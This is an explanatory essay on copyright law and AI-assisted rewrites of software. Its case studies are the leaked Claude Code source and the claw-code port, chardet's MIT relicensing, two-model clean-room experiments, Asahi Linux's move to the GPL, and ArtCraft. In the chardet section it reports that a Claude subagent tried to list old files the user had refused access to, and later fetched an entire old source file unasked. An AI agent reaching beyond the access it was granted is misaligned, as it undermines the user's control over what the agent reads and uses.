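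In *DevLicOps*, a guide for IT managers, Sharma, Wright and colleagues (2025) reviewed the terms of the large vendors and found the exclusions so broad that they advise most firms to assume they have no protection. Nearly every indemnity excluded code that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products, as programmers normally do. The filter can make this worse if it leads to more generic suggestions that need more editing. An exclusion that covers only claims caused by the customer's own changes leaves much more protection.

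The terms are least helpful to a customer who gives an assistant a competitor's source code and asks for a new version. Sharma and colleagues point out that if the customer's input leads to infringing output, the customer may have to indemnify the vendor.

One recommended routine does not rely on the vendor. The company scans code automatically whenever a programmer sends it to the shared repository, the first reliable point at which code from every assistant passes through one place. Trained reviewers then examine what the scanner flags, and code from unapproved assistants stays in a separate directory until someone clears it. If a passage matches a GPL project, the programmer may have to rewrite it from scratch, because altering a few lines until the scanner stops flagging it does not remove the copied expression.

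### Private code and the meaning of a score

A scanner can match code only against what its index contains. Copilot's index covers only public GitHub repositories. GitHub refreshes it every few months, and code from repositories deleted before a refresh may be missing. If a company's private source code leaks and GitHub takes the copies down, a model may have trained on them even though Copilot's filter has nothing to match against. FOSSA's *Snippet Scanning* warns customers that a first scan may be slow because most of their files will not be in its database.

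A clean report means only that the code resembles nothing in the scanning tool's index. It offers almost no protection against copying from proprietary programs, whose owners are the most likely to sue.

The owner of private code is better placed to find copies of it. SCANOSS lets users build their own database, so a company could index its private code and search published programs for copies. It could also run JPlag on its own program and a rival's if it had the source code for both. But if the rival distributes only compiled code, the company may not see the source before a lawsuit.

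A perfect match does not prove copyright infringement by itself. These tools do not filter out unprotected material, so JPlag would score an exact copy of `sort_scores` at 100% even though almost nothing in the function survives the *Altai* test. The score can help prove copying, but it does not show who copied from whom, and both programs may have taken the function from a textbook.

A low score can be just as misleading, because a translation of a large program may share few fingerprints with the original and still keep its structure. The JPlag score that chardet's maintainer cited in defence of his AI rewrite has this limitation. JPlag measures how many structural tokens two programs share in long runs, but a court could also consider how the author selected and arranged the parts.

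## The Claude Code leak: an AI translation of a 512,000-line program

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding assistant, Claude Code, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. Within hours a developer had used OpenAI's rival assistant, Codex, to start a version in another programming language, which he called a clean-room rewrite. The owner of a private program can seldom find out how someone made such a rewrite, but this developer described his work in public.

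### The leak and the takedown notices

Users normally receive Claude Code in a compressed form that is very hard to read. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that Anthropic had also uploaded the original code to npm, a service where developers share software. The upload included a source map, a debugging file that links the finished program to its source, according to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*. Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake "caused by human error, not a security breach". An early version of Claude Code had leaked similarly in February 2025. The following month, Anthropic (2025) sent GitHub a copyright notice over Claude Code, and GitHub disabled 15 repositories.

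The 2026 leak exposed Claude Code's harness but not its model. The harness is the software that assembles the model's instructions, lets it use tools such as a file reader, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, suggests that the harness may be what makes Claude Code so valuable.

Copies soon appeared on GitHub, and Anthropic sent a takedown notice the same day. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, a website that hosts users' files can avoid liability for their infringements if it promptly removes the files a copyright owner complains about. The owner doesn't need a court order. The user can object, and the site then normally restores the files unless the owner sues.

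Anthropic's notice named one repository and nearly 100 forks. A fork is a user's own copy of a repository, which GitHub keeps linked to the original. In 2014 GitHub began requiring copyright owners to investigate and list each fork because forks can differ greatly from the original, according to its post *A Better DMCA Process* (2014). GitHub now makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories if the owner states that all or most of the forks infringe. After Anthropic's notice, GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. Many were legitimate forks of a public repository that Anthropic maintains, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

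One of the forks belonged to a developer known as Theo, who had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for Claude Code. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that removing such forks "was not intentional". Anthropic soon cut the takedown to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. The newsletter writer Gergely Orosz overstated the law when he argued that it is illegal to file a takedown notice for something that does not infringe copyright. The law provides damages only against a person who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes, as GitHub warns in its guide for copyright owners. A careless notice can still do a lot of harm. Jenkins reports that GitHub received 2,661 takedown notices in 2025 and that they affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 per notice.

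### What Codex had to work from

Sigrid Jin, a Korean programmer who had been one of Claude Code's heaviest users, made the new version. *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), the description he posted with the program, begins with him waking at 4 a.m. to a phone full of notifications. He had the leaked code on his computer, and his girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action. He "ported the core features to Python from scratch" and published them before sunrise as claw-code. The project gained 50,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in two hours.

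Jin called the Python version a clean-room rewrite made "without copying any proprietary source", but his own account makes that hard to accept. He had studied the leaked code, and his repository contained a copy of it that he later removed. Codex did the work through oh-my-codex, a tool that coordinates its sessions, and the process started with "reading the original harness structure". Jin also provided a command, `parity-audit`, that compares the Python version with a copy of the leaked code on the user's own computer.

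Codex very probably had at least part of the original code in its input, because Jin wrote that the whole session, including the reading, ran through the tool, and the code was on his machine. He did not list the files that Codex opened, though, so it might have worked only from his notes. If Anthropic sued, it could ask for the session logs.

Altai kept Arney, who knew the source, out of its rewrite. At claw-code, the person who had read the source also directed the rewrite and checked the results against the source. An AI version of Altai's procedure would need one session to read the source and write a functional description, a check that the description contained no copied expression, and a second session to write the new program without seeing the source. The model in the second session should also not have been trained on the leaked code, which will be harder to guarantee for models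 trained after March 2026.

Because Jin read the source, he cannot plausibly claim that he created the program independently. He could still win, as Altai did, if claw-code kept little protected expression.

The first version probably kept less of Claude Code than the publicity suggested. The legal writer Sena Evren wrote that a developer had rewritten "the entire thing" before breakfast, but Jin's source folder contained eight Python files, several of which only listed or summarised parts of the original. Jin admitted that his program did not yet do everything Claude Code did. But the project grew quickly. By 5 April, *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026) included a version in Rust, a faster language than Python. According to a note dated 3 April, working code had replaced the placeholders.

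### A verbatim copy

No court had ruled on Anthropic's rights in the leaked code when Evren wrote in the spring, and no ruling has been reported since. Even so, existing law is fairly clear about some kinds of copying.

The people who reposted the leaked files made verbatim copies, and so did Jin while his repository contained them. Anthropic's mistake did not give them permission to copy the code, because an owner who publishes by accident keeps the copyright. If copyright protects the code, they almost certainly infringed, since much of a program this large would remain protected after filtration.

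Fair use would be very hard to establish for the reposted copies, because these users, unlike Google, copied all the implementing code. *Sega* and *Connectix* might excuse a private copy made to study how Claude Code works, but publishing the files goes well beyond study. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) noted that other developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, so it would also be hard to show that the copying was necessary.

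The analysis would be the same if an assistant had written out the 512,000 lines. It would almost certainly have had the files in its input, since no experiment has shown a model reproducing a program of that size from its training data. The user would then have supplied the original, so it is implausible that they would not have known about the copying.

### A translation into another language

A translation changes nearly every character of the code and can keep nearly every decision. Suppose that a harness contains the following TypeScript function, which is invented for illustration. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so the function drops messages when a conversation gets too long, but never those the user has pinned:

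```typescript
function trimHistory(messages: Message[], limit: number): Message[] {
  let used = 0;
  const kept: Message[] = [];
  for (const m of [...messages].reverse()) {   // newest first
    const cost = m.pinned ? 0 : m.tokens;
    if (used + cost > limit) continue;         // too long, try an older one
    used += cost;
    kept.unshift(m);                           // put it at the front
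  }
  return kept;
}
```

A line-by-line translation into Python would look like this:

```python
def trim_history(messages, limit):
    used = 0
    kept = []
    for m in reversed(messages):
        cost = 0 if m.pinned else m.tokens
        if used + cost > limit:
            continue
        used += cost
        kept.insert(0, m)
    return kept
```

Both versions start from the newest message and don't count pinned messages toward the limit. When a message is too long, they skip it and look for an older one that fits. A programmer working from a general description might well have stopped at that message, so this choice would help to prove copying. But the choice is also part of a method, and a court might find nothing protected in a single function this short. The claim becomes stronger when someone translates hundreds of files this way, because the new program also keeps the division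 into functions and files, the order of the steps and the form of the data passed between them.

Evren writes that infringement requires "substantial verbatim reproduction". This is too narrow, since the Copyright Act gives owners control over derivative works and lists translations as its first example. In *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit concluded that a derivative work must incorporate the earlier work, literally or nonliterally. The court explained that a translation of an English novel puts the novel's original expression into another language, and that film versions and abridgments also carry over expression from the original.

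That decision is better known for limiting what counts as a derivative work. Oracle sells PeopleSoft, a program businesses use for payroll, recruitment and accounts. Rimini Street competes with Oracle to support PeopleSoft's users, which includes writing updates when tax laws change. A trial judge in Nevada had held that Rimini's files were derivative works because they worked only with PeopleSoft, even if they contained none of Oracle's code. The Ninth Circuit rejected this test and sent the case back.

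The judges relied on two earlier video game cases. One was about the Game Genie, which plugged in between a Nintendo cartridge and the console. It changed a game by blocking one value that the cartridge sent. It was useless without Nintendo's products, but it was not a derivative work because it contained nothing from the games. The other case was about extra levels that a company sold for *Duke Nukem 3D*. The levels contained none of the game's art files, but they were derivative works because they continued its story.

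An add-on that works only with Claude Code would therefore be lawful under *Rimini* if it takes no expression from the program. A complete translation would still be a derivative work if it takes protected expression. The Ninth Circuit also quoted the *SAS* decision, which lists a program's architecture among its nonliteral elements, so Jin's claim that claw-code "captures the architectural patterns" of Claude Code is a risky defence. Anthropic would still have to show that those patterns survive filtration.

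The English text inside the program would be easier to compare. A harness contains instructions to the model about its tone, its tools and how it should work. A programmer who translates TypeScript into Python has no reason to translate these instructions, so they may appear word for word in the new program. They are also closer to ordinary prose than the surrounding code is. Although they serve a function, there are usually many ways to phrase an instruction, so merger would seldom excuse copying them. Anyone comparing claw-code with the leaked files should look at these passages first.

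A translator's fair use defence would be weaker than Google's because the translation does the same job on the same computers and carries over implementing code as well as declaring code. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), the rewrite was meant to keep the information available without risking a takedown. A written description of how the harness works would have done this without a translation.

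### A new program with the same behaviour

Now suppose that a programmer has never seen `trimHistory` and knows only that the harness keeps pinned messages and as much of the recent conversation as fits:

```python
def fit_conversation(log, budget):
    start = len(log)
    while start > 0 and sum(m.tokens for m in log[start - 1:]
                            if not m.pinned) <= budget:
        start -= 1
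    return [m for m in log[:start] if m.pinned] + log[start:]
```

This function finds the longest stretch of recent messages that fits and adds the older pinned ones. It does nearly the same job as `trimHistory`, except that it stops at the first message that is too long. It shares only an idea with the original, so a whole program written this way would not infringe, even if it competed directly with Claude Code and users could hardly tell the two apart.

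Architecture is harder to classify because the word covers very different levels of detail. Nearly every coding agent sends a request to a model, runs the tool the model chooses, returns the result and repeats. This loop is an idea. A particular list of subsystems, with their names and the files they occupy, is closer to the arrangement of Java packages that the Federal Circuit protected in 2014. Claw-code took elements from both levels:

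| Part of Claude Code | Its place in the early claw-code | How strong Anthropic's claim would be |
|---|---|---|
| General working cycle of the agent | Jin set out to reproduce it | Very weak, since it is a method |
| Commands that users type | Claw-code listed them | Weak, because users had learned them, as programmers had learned Java's declarations |
| Tools that the model can call | Claw-code listed them | Weak for obvious tools such as reading a file, and stronger for the selection as a whole |
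| Names of subsystems and layout of the main files | Claw-code followed them closely | Moderate, because Anthropic could have chosen others and outsiders had not learned them |
| Implementing code | Claw-code had only part of it | Strong wherever the Python follows the original step by step |

On this evidence, the early Python version infringed slightly or not at all, apart from the leaked files that had accompanied it. The main difficulty is the names and layout, which Google's fair use defence covers poorly. A court might still treat a short list of names as unprotected or as too small a part of the program to matter.

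The later versions are harder to assess because they had much more working code. An assistant given a TypeScript file and asked for the same thing in Rust will probably translate it, but if asked only for a feature, it may write something new. Jenkins quotes the project's statement that "independent code audits" found no proprietary source code, but a search for matching text can miss a translation. Jenkins considers the question legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs. Claw-code was still online when Jenkins wrote on 30 April, and Anthropic's narrowed takedown covered only the direct copies.

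### If a model wrote the original

This assumes that copyright protects Claude Code. Jenkins quotes a report that "around 90% of Claude Code is written with Claude Code", and American copyright requires a human author. If Claude wrote most of the program, people who copied it can argue that Anthropic holds copyright in much less of it than it claims.

The leading decision is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), from the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture made by his AI system, listing the system as its only author. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author because, under the Act, authors can own property, pass rights to their heirs and sign documents, the length of copyright depends on the author's lifetime, and machines are treated as tools. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in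 March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

Thaler had insisted that no human contributed to the picture. His argument that he was its author because he had built and used the system came too late, so the judges did not decide it. They also wrote that the rule "does not impede the protection of works made with artificial intelligence", as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code as a tool, so *Thaler* alone would not defeat the company's claim.

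The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI is a greater obstacle. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright covers AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements. They can do this by creatively arranging or modifying the output, or by supplying work of their own that remains recognisable in the result. Using AI to assist, or including AI material in a larger human work, does not forfeit protection. But the report found that with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office AI Report Says Creative Prompting Doesn’t Constitute Authorship*, 2025).

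This has some support in older software law. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that a payroll company did not become an author of its software by telling a programmer what the software should do. A programmer who prompts an AI tool is in a similar position to the payroll company, except that no human writes the code and owns the copyright. But courts don't have to follow the Copyright Office's reading of the statute, and Evren points out that no court has applied the human authorship rule to code from an AI coding tool.

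Evren describes an ordinary session in which a programmer asks for a module that limits how often users can call a service. The assistant writes five files and revises them three times, and the programmer runs the tests and accepts the result. In the Office's view, the programmer has probably written nothing that copyright protects. Programmers have a stronger claim to copyright if they rewrite the error handling, reorganise the files or start from code written by hand. Evren advises developers to record such decisions in their notes and project history, where a court could see them.

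Evren also counts the choice of an architecture as a sign of authorship. This is less secure, because a general plan may be only an idea, and a model told to follow it may supply all the expression. Selecting and arranging finished pieces is a better basis. In 2023 the Copyright Office registered the human author's text and her arrangement of words and images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, but not the pictures themselves. The closest case on prompting is *Allen v. Perlmutter*, in which the artist Jason Allen seeks copyright in a picture that took more than 600 prompts and some editing by hand. It was undecided when Evren wrote.

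The 90% figure for Claude Code doesn't measure how closely Anthropic's engineers controlled or edited what the model wrote. Even if the model wrote 90% of the lines and copyright protected none of them, about 51,000 lines would remain, more than enough for a lawsuit. A court could filter out the AI-written lines, as it would public domain material, and compare the rest with the translation.

This argument would help some copiers much more than others. It would probably fail for someone who posted the entire program, because they also copied every human-written line and the whole human arrangement. A translator could benefit more, because the code translated most closely might be code that Claude wrote. Someone who copied only a few functions could escape liability altogether if no person had shaped those functions.

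Anthropic has not had to answer these questions to get copies removed. A takedown notice requires a statement of good faith but no proof of who wrote the code. Anthropic would have to register the code before suing, and the Copyright Office asks applicants to identify substantial AI-generated parts. A registration that failed to disclose them could be challenged.

Other software companies have as much at stake. Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, cites estimates that AI writes about half of all new code and, at Google, three-quarters. If none of that code had copyright, he argues, much of a profitable industry's work would be in the public domain. He doubts that the law is as settled as many people assume, partly because the well-known refusals of copyright for AI work all come from the United States. British law, for instance, treats the person who arranged for a computer-generated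 work to be made as its author.

The human authorship rule affects claw-code too. By April its maintainers boasted that it was maintained by AI agents, "not by human hands". That would make it difficult for them to claim copyright in the program or enforce a licence on it. It would not protect them from Anthropic, though, because a program can infringe someone else's copyright whether or not it has any of its own. Jenkins suggests that claw-code's likely lack of originality makes it a derivative work, but whether a program is original and whether it is derivative are separate questions.

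### Trade secrets

Anthropic could also turn to trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The leaked code contained at least one plausible trade secret, a process Anthropic calls dreaming, in which the model periodically reviews its tasks and consolidates its memories. A competitor could write its own version of this process without infringing copyright.

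American federal law also covers people who use a secret they know was revealed to them by accident, and Jin knew how the code had come out. Anthropic's difficulty is that the information may no longer be secret. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court overturned an order against a man who had posted code for unlocking DVDs, because others had already spread it so widely that it was probably no longer secret. Claude Code's source spread across GitHub within hours. A defendant could also cite the February 2025 leak as evidence that Anthropic had not been careful enough.

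An owner whose code has not become public is in a better position. If an employee takes a private program to a competitor and has an assistant rewrite it, the new version may contain no protected expression, but the owner could still sue over the trade secrets the assistant carried into it, much as Computer Associates did after Altai's clean-room rewrite.

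## chardet: an AI rewrite released under a new licence

The Python library chardet guesses which encoding a piece of text uses. An encoding is a way of storing characters as numbers, and the same numbers can stand for different characters in different encodings. For example, the bytes `C4 E3` are the Chinese character 你 in one common encoding, two accented letters in another, and an error in UTF-8, the encoding most web pages use. Mark Pilgrim translated a detector from Mozilla's C++ code into Python and released it as chardet in 2006 under the LGPL. He withdrew from the internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012. It has more than 130 million downloads a month.

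In 2015, Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, the set of modules that comes with every copy of Python. They dropped the idea because those modules need permissive licences and chardet was under the LGPL. Blanchard couldn't change the licence on his own, since Pilgrim and other contributors held copyright in what they had written. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes him writing in 2021: "Believe me, if we could, I would."

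On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released version 7.0.0, which Claude Code had written to his requirements in five days. chardet's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite" that keeps the same package name and public interface and runs 41 times faster than version 6.0.0. Anyone who updated the library in the usual way received both the new program and the new licence.

### What Claude read

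Sigrid Jin described his work on claw-code in general terms. Blanchard published his design documents and the full transcripts of his sessions with Claude, so outsiders can check which old files Claude opened and when.

Blanchard started with an empty repository, told Claude not to use any GPL or LGPL code, and set Claude Code to ask permission before running anything except Git commands. On the first day a subagent, a helper that Claude starts for part of a job, tried to list the old version's files on his computer. He refused twice, and the attempts stopped after he moved the new project to a different folder.

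Blanchard himself then told Claude to read several old files, including a table of encodings, a list matching encodings to languages, and a script that prepares training data for the statistical models. He had written nearly all of this material, and authors can reuse their own code whatever licence they have given to others.

The most serious exposure came on 27 February, when Claude was adding code to keep old programs working. Its subagents fetched all 567 lines of `universaldetector.py`, the file that coordinated detection in version 6.0.0. Blanchard had not asked for this, and he admits that the file contained design patterns from Mozilla. Git, which records who last changed each line, credits 510 of the lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. This probably understates Pilgrim's share, because a line he wrote is credited to Blanchard once Blanchard edits it. The timing is better evidence for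 Blanchard, because Claude had finished the detection engine two days earlier and the file could not have influenced its original design. The transcripts contain no sign that Claude opened the old detectors or their frequency tables.

Blanchard's first public account overstated how separate the rewrite was from the old code. He told Pilgrim that he had begun "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree". Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, noticed from the published plan that Claude had consulted one of the old files, and Blanchard later listed the others.

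Anthropic had also almost certainly trained Claude on chardet, and Claude could reproduce the library's design much better than its text. When Blanchard asked Claude to describe the library from memory, with no web access, it traced `C4 E3` through the old program byte by byte and explained why the program would rule out UTF-8 but keep the Chinese encoding. But it left out several detectors, got a formula wrong, and invented names for steps that the source code only numbers.

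The model was apparently Claude Opus 4.6, which copied little in the experiment by Ding and colleagues. Some later Claude models copied far more, so a maintainer who gave Blanchard's instructions to one of them might get a much closer copy.

### Clean rooms and prior exposure

On 4 March Pilgrim reappeared on GitHub to object. He argued that calling version 7 a complete rewrite was irrelevant because the maintainers had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". He added that using a code generator gave them no additional rights. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a way to make sure the new program is not a derivative work, and that he could show version 7 was not one by comparing the programs directly.

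In the argument that followed, people often mixed up three questions: whether Blanchard had run a clean room, whether knowing the old code made the new code a copy, and whether the two programs share protected expression. Blanchard agrees that he did not run a clean room. He wrote the requirements after more than a decade with the old code, and Claude wrote the program after training on it.

However, no law requires a clean room, whose purpose is to produce evidence that nobody copied. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that nobody who reimplements public code can completely avoid exposure to it, and suggests that an AI system can help by acting as a neutral party between the person who writes the specification and the finished code. Claude was not very neutral here because it could recite much of chardet's design.

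Prior exposure is evidence of access, but an owner must also prove similarity. The Ninth Circuit used to accept weaker similarity when the evidence of access was strong, but it abandoned that rule in 2020 in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". Blanchard's years with chardet therefore cannot make up for a lack of similarity. They would hurt him if someone found a distinctive passage in both programs, because he could not plausibly call it a coincidence.

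The same reasoning applies to Claude. If its weights contain a copy of chardet, as the Munich court found another model's weights contained song lyrics, Pilgrim might have a claim against Anthropic, but the claim would be about the model. Claude's reading of the old files is also easier to defend than Codex's reading of the leaked Claude Code, because the LGPL lets anyone copy and study chardet.

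Willison mentions a comment that it would be absurd if volunteering to maintain a library barred Blanchard from ever writing a similar one. A rule that treated exposure to code as copying would bar most experienced programmers from writing software similar to code they had seen.

### How similar the versions are

Blanchard ran JPlag, a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs, on 19 versions of chardet. JPlag's average score is based on the matching tokens in both programs, and its maximum score is the share of the shorter program that matches.

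| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 3.0.0 and 4.0.0 | 82.99% | 94.09% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

Most neighbouring versions before 6.0.0 scored above 80% on average. Version 6.0.0 averaged only 3.3%, although its detection code was largely unchanged, because Blanchard had added some 250,000 lines of generated language data. The average alone can therefore be misleading, but the maximum score still revealed the copying.

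The maximum similarity between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 was only 1.30%. JPlag found three matches totalling 47 tokens, which implies that version 7.0.0 has about 3,600 tokens. One match was a list of imports and another was the standard setup for a command-line tool. In the third, JPlag matched a list of language codes with a series of unrelated variables.

These scores rule out renamed or lightly edited code, but not a thorough rewrite or a translation, which JPlag can easily miss. Corbet gives the example of a translation of chardet into Lisp, which most people would agree was derived from the original. Pilgrim's own version was a translation from C++ into Python. A useful control would have been to have Claude rewrite the old files one at a time, keeping their design, and see how low the score fell, but Blanchard did not report one.

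Blanchard's comparison of the designs is more persuasive. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side, each with a running confidence score, and chose the result with the highest score. Version 7.0.0 passes the text through twelve stages, each of which either identifies the encoding or rules some out. The old program checked Chinese and Japanese text one byte at a time using hand-written tables, whereas the new one uses Python's built-in decoder to check whether the bytes are valid. Blanchard also counts about 4,000 lines of Python, compared with 10,600 in version 6.0.0, excluding generated data. A translation would have kept the old detectors or something close to them.

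The two designs still share general techniques, such as ruling out invalid encodings before scoring the rest by frequency. Blanchard found the same techniques in detectors by Google, IBM and the Firefox developer Henri Sivonen, who wrote his from scratch. A court applying the *Altai* test would probably filter these techniques out as ideas or accepted practice.

The best remaining evidence for Pilgrim is a 10% overlap between `universaldetector.py` and its replacement, found by Copydetect, a tool that uses winnowing. Part of the overlap is the public interface. The rest is a method of recognising one family of encodings by counting zero bytes, and a table that pairs related encodings, such as two Korean ones. Blanchard argues that anyone would arrive at these independently. That is doubtful for the table, because his own log lists a table of this kind among the things Claude took from the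 old file. But the pairings are largely facts about encodings, and existing programs depend on them, so a court would probably filter out the table too.

Richard Fontana, a lawyer who co-wrote version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, said in a comment that Willison quotes that he saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to be under the LGPL. He wrote that nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified protected expression that persisted from earlier versions. Meeker thinks Fontana is probably right as a matter of copyright. The German lawyer Chan-jo Jun suggested considering the program's architecture, not only its text. According to Blanchard, Jun accepted that a program with a genuinely new architecture might be free of the old licence.

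Version 7.0.0 probably does not infringe, based on the published evidence. That assessment could change if Pilgrim pointed to a particular passage, but the passage would have to contain his own expression, since much of the original design came from Mozilla. There are no reports that he has sued.

Blanchard changed the licence again on 24 March, from MIT to 0BSD, which doesn't even require attribution. According to the chardet changelog, the change also covers all the earlier 7.x releases. Blanchard said 0BSD avoids the question of whether anyone holds copyright in code that Claude wrote, because it has no conditions to enforce. The change does not affect Pilgrim's objection. If version 7.0.0 were a derivative work of Pilgrim's code, Blanchard could not have offered it under either licence, and companies that distribute it would be infringing without knowing it.

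### The old interface and the old name

A program that calls `chardet.detect(data)` works unchanged with version 7.0.0, which also accepts most of the old options. *Google v. Oracle* supports copying this interface, because programmers had already learned the names, Claude wrote new implementing code, and the names are a very small part of the library. Unlike Android, version 7.0.0 runs on the same computers as the original and is meant to replace it, so Blanchard can't claim a new computing environment. But chardet was always free, and Pilgrim had left the project long before, so it is hard to identify a market he lost.

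Blanchard also cites *Google v. Oracle* as a fallback in case other protected material survived the rewrite, noting that Google copied 11,500 lines and still won. The decision would help him much less with anything left over from the old detection engine, because that would be implementing code.

Many critics objected more to the name than to the rewrite. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that independent code "deserves an independent identity" and that the value lies in the trust people have in the name chardet. Corbet thought that a new module with a name like "detectchar" would have drawn far fewer objections. Blanchard replied that many projects would have stayed on the slower version rather than switch to a new package.

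Copyright doesn't protect a short name, so reusing the name does not make the code a copy. Meeker treats it as a trademark question and suggests that Blanchard may effectively control the name after so many years as maintainer. Users still have a fair complaint, because an ordinary update moved them to a program whose licence was in dispute.

### Two models with a wall between them

A cleaner process would keep the original code away from whatever writes the new code. Hanmongkolchai (2025) tried this in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* by dividing the work between two models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model with undisclosed training data, read a task and the existing code and added step-by-step instructions as comments. A weaker model then wrote the code by following the comments.

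Hanmongkolchai tested three weaker models, Comma, StarCoder2 and Phi-4, on 105 small Python editing problems, with 20 attempts at each. Comma's developers trained it only on openly licensed material. StarCoder2's training data included permissively licensed code and code with no stated licence. Microsoft has not disclosed what it trained Phi-4 on. The table shows the share of attempts that passed every test when the model received detailed task descriptions.

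| Model that wrote the code | Working alone | With Gemini's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 9% | 21% |
| StarCoder2 | 35% | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 69% |

Gemini alone reached 58%. The instructions helped all three models, but the model with the cleanest training data still failed about 80% of the time.

In a small trial with the *Quake III Arena* function, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote instructions that mentioned "a magic number" without giving it. StarCoder2 filled in `0x5F3759DF` anyway, so it must have learned the constant in training. Its code was less like the original than the version it wrote without instructions, but it still drew on the original despite the separation between the two models. Comma produced code that did not work. Careful selection of training data may not solve this, because people often republish code under the wrong licence, and a model's developers may not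 notice.

The instructions can also carry expression from one model to the other. For a password checker, Gemini's instructions named a variable `special_characters`, included a suggested set of symbols for it, and described a loop that returns `True` at the first match. Phi-4 wrote exactly that code. If the strong model described a rival's program in this much detail, the result could be close to a translation.

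The experiment was also about editing, so the weaker model received the existing code along with the comments. Providing the existing code would defeat the purpose of rewriting someone else's program. Hanmongkolchai measured whether the code worked, not how closely it resembled earlier code, and does not claim that the method meets the legal standard for a clean room.

### Copyleft and Asahi Linux

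If anyone can have a model rewrite a copyleft program and release it under other terms, copyleft licences become much less effective. Blanchard accepts that this concern is legitimate, but argues that companies have long done the same thing with teams of engineers. Corbet adds that the technique would threaten every other kind of software licence too. Meeker is less alarmed, because whoever rewrites a program has to maintain the new version separately and persuade people to trust it, which is usually a greater burden than complying with the licence. Blanchard avoided both burdens because he already maintained chardet and kept its name.

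Asahi Linux has moved in the opposite direction, from MIT to the GPL, after outsiders copied its unfinished code or used language models to disguise it. In a statement reproduced by Slashdot, the project also blamed the "insatiable appetite of frontier AI labs for high-quality training data". Asahi does not accept AI-generated contributions. The It's FOSS article that Slashdot drew on said that, as far as its writer could tell, Asahi was the first major project to adopt copyleft specifically because of AI-assisted copying.

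The project did not identify the people responsible. The same article mentions two recent AI-assisted forks as background. Aurora Silicon develops a graphics driver based on Asahi's, and Gravity Linux split from Asahi in a disagreement over language models. The article adds that Gravity Linux is open source, sells nothing and discloses its use of AI.

Linuxiac reported that by mid-November Asahi had begun changing its repositories but had not finished. Asahi has not explained whether it asked past contributors for permission. It may not need their permission, because the MIT licence lets recipients sublicense the code, and most developers take this to mean that they can add stricter terms if they keep the original notice. Readers of Corbet's article argued about this. Asahi can't withdraw the MIT licence from code it has already published, so anyone can go on using the older versions. Chardet's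 change was harder to justify than Asahi's because it loosened the terms, which only the copyright owners can do.

The GPL also won't protect much of what makes Asahi's work valuable. Apple doesn't document its hardware for outsiders, so the volunteers have to discover how it behaves. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026) describes nearly five years of work by one developer on Thunderbolt, the high-speed connection on Apple's computers. The team found that some apparently random writes to the chip's power-management controls were resetting the Thunderbolt hardware. This is a fact about Apple's chip, so a competitor could have a model extract it from the GPL code and write a new driver around it. The competitor would infringe only if it also copied the way Asahi's developers wrote their driver.

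The change will also affect people who did nothing wrong, such as the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system that relies on Asahi's program for starting up Apple machines.

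## Rebuilding Adobe's programs and old video games with AI

Blanchard could let Claude read parts of the old chardet because its source code was public. Adobe and most game studios keep their source code private, so anyone rebuilding their programs has to watch what the software does or take the compiled version apart. In autumn 2026 people used AI to do both, and the law treats the two methods very differently.

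### ArtCraft

On 3 October 2026 the developer Brandon Thomas announced free replacements for seven Adobe applications: Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere, Lightroom, After Effects, InDesign and Acrobat Pro. He built them in the programming language Rust with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released eleven days earlier, and published them under his company's name, ArtCraft.

Thomas calls the programs clean-room work, which means he claims to have used public specifications and observations of Adobe's software, but none of its code or artwork (Guadamuz, 2026, *Recreating Adobe*). PhotoCraft, the Photoshop replacement, follows Adobe's published description of PSD, the format in which Photoshop saves files. Guadamuz, who teaches law in Britain, adds that outsiders do not know how much of the code Claude wrote or whether the process would stand up to scrutiny.

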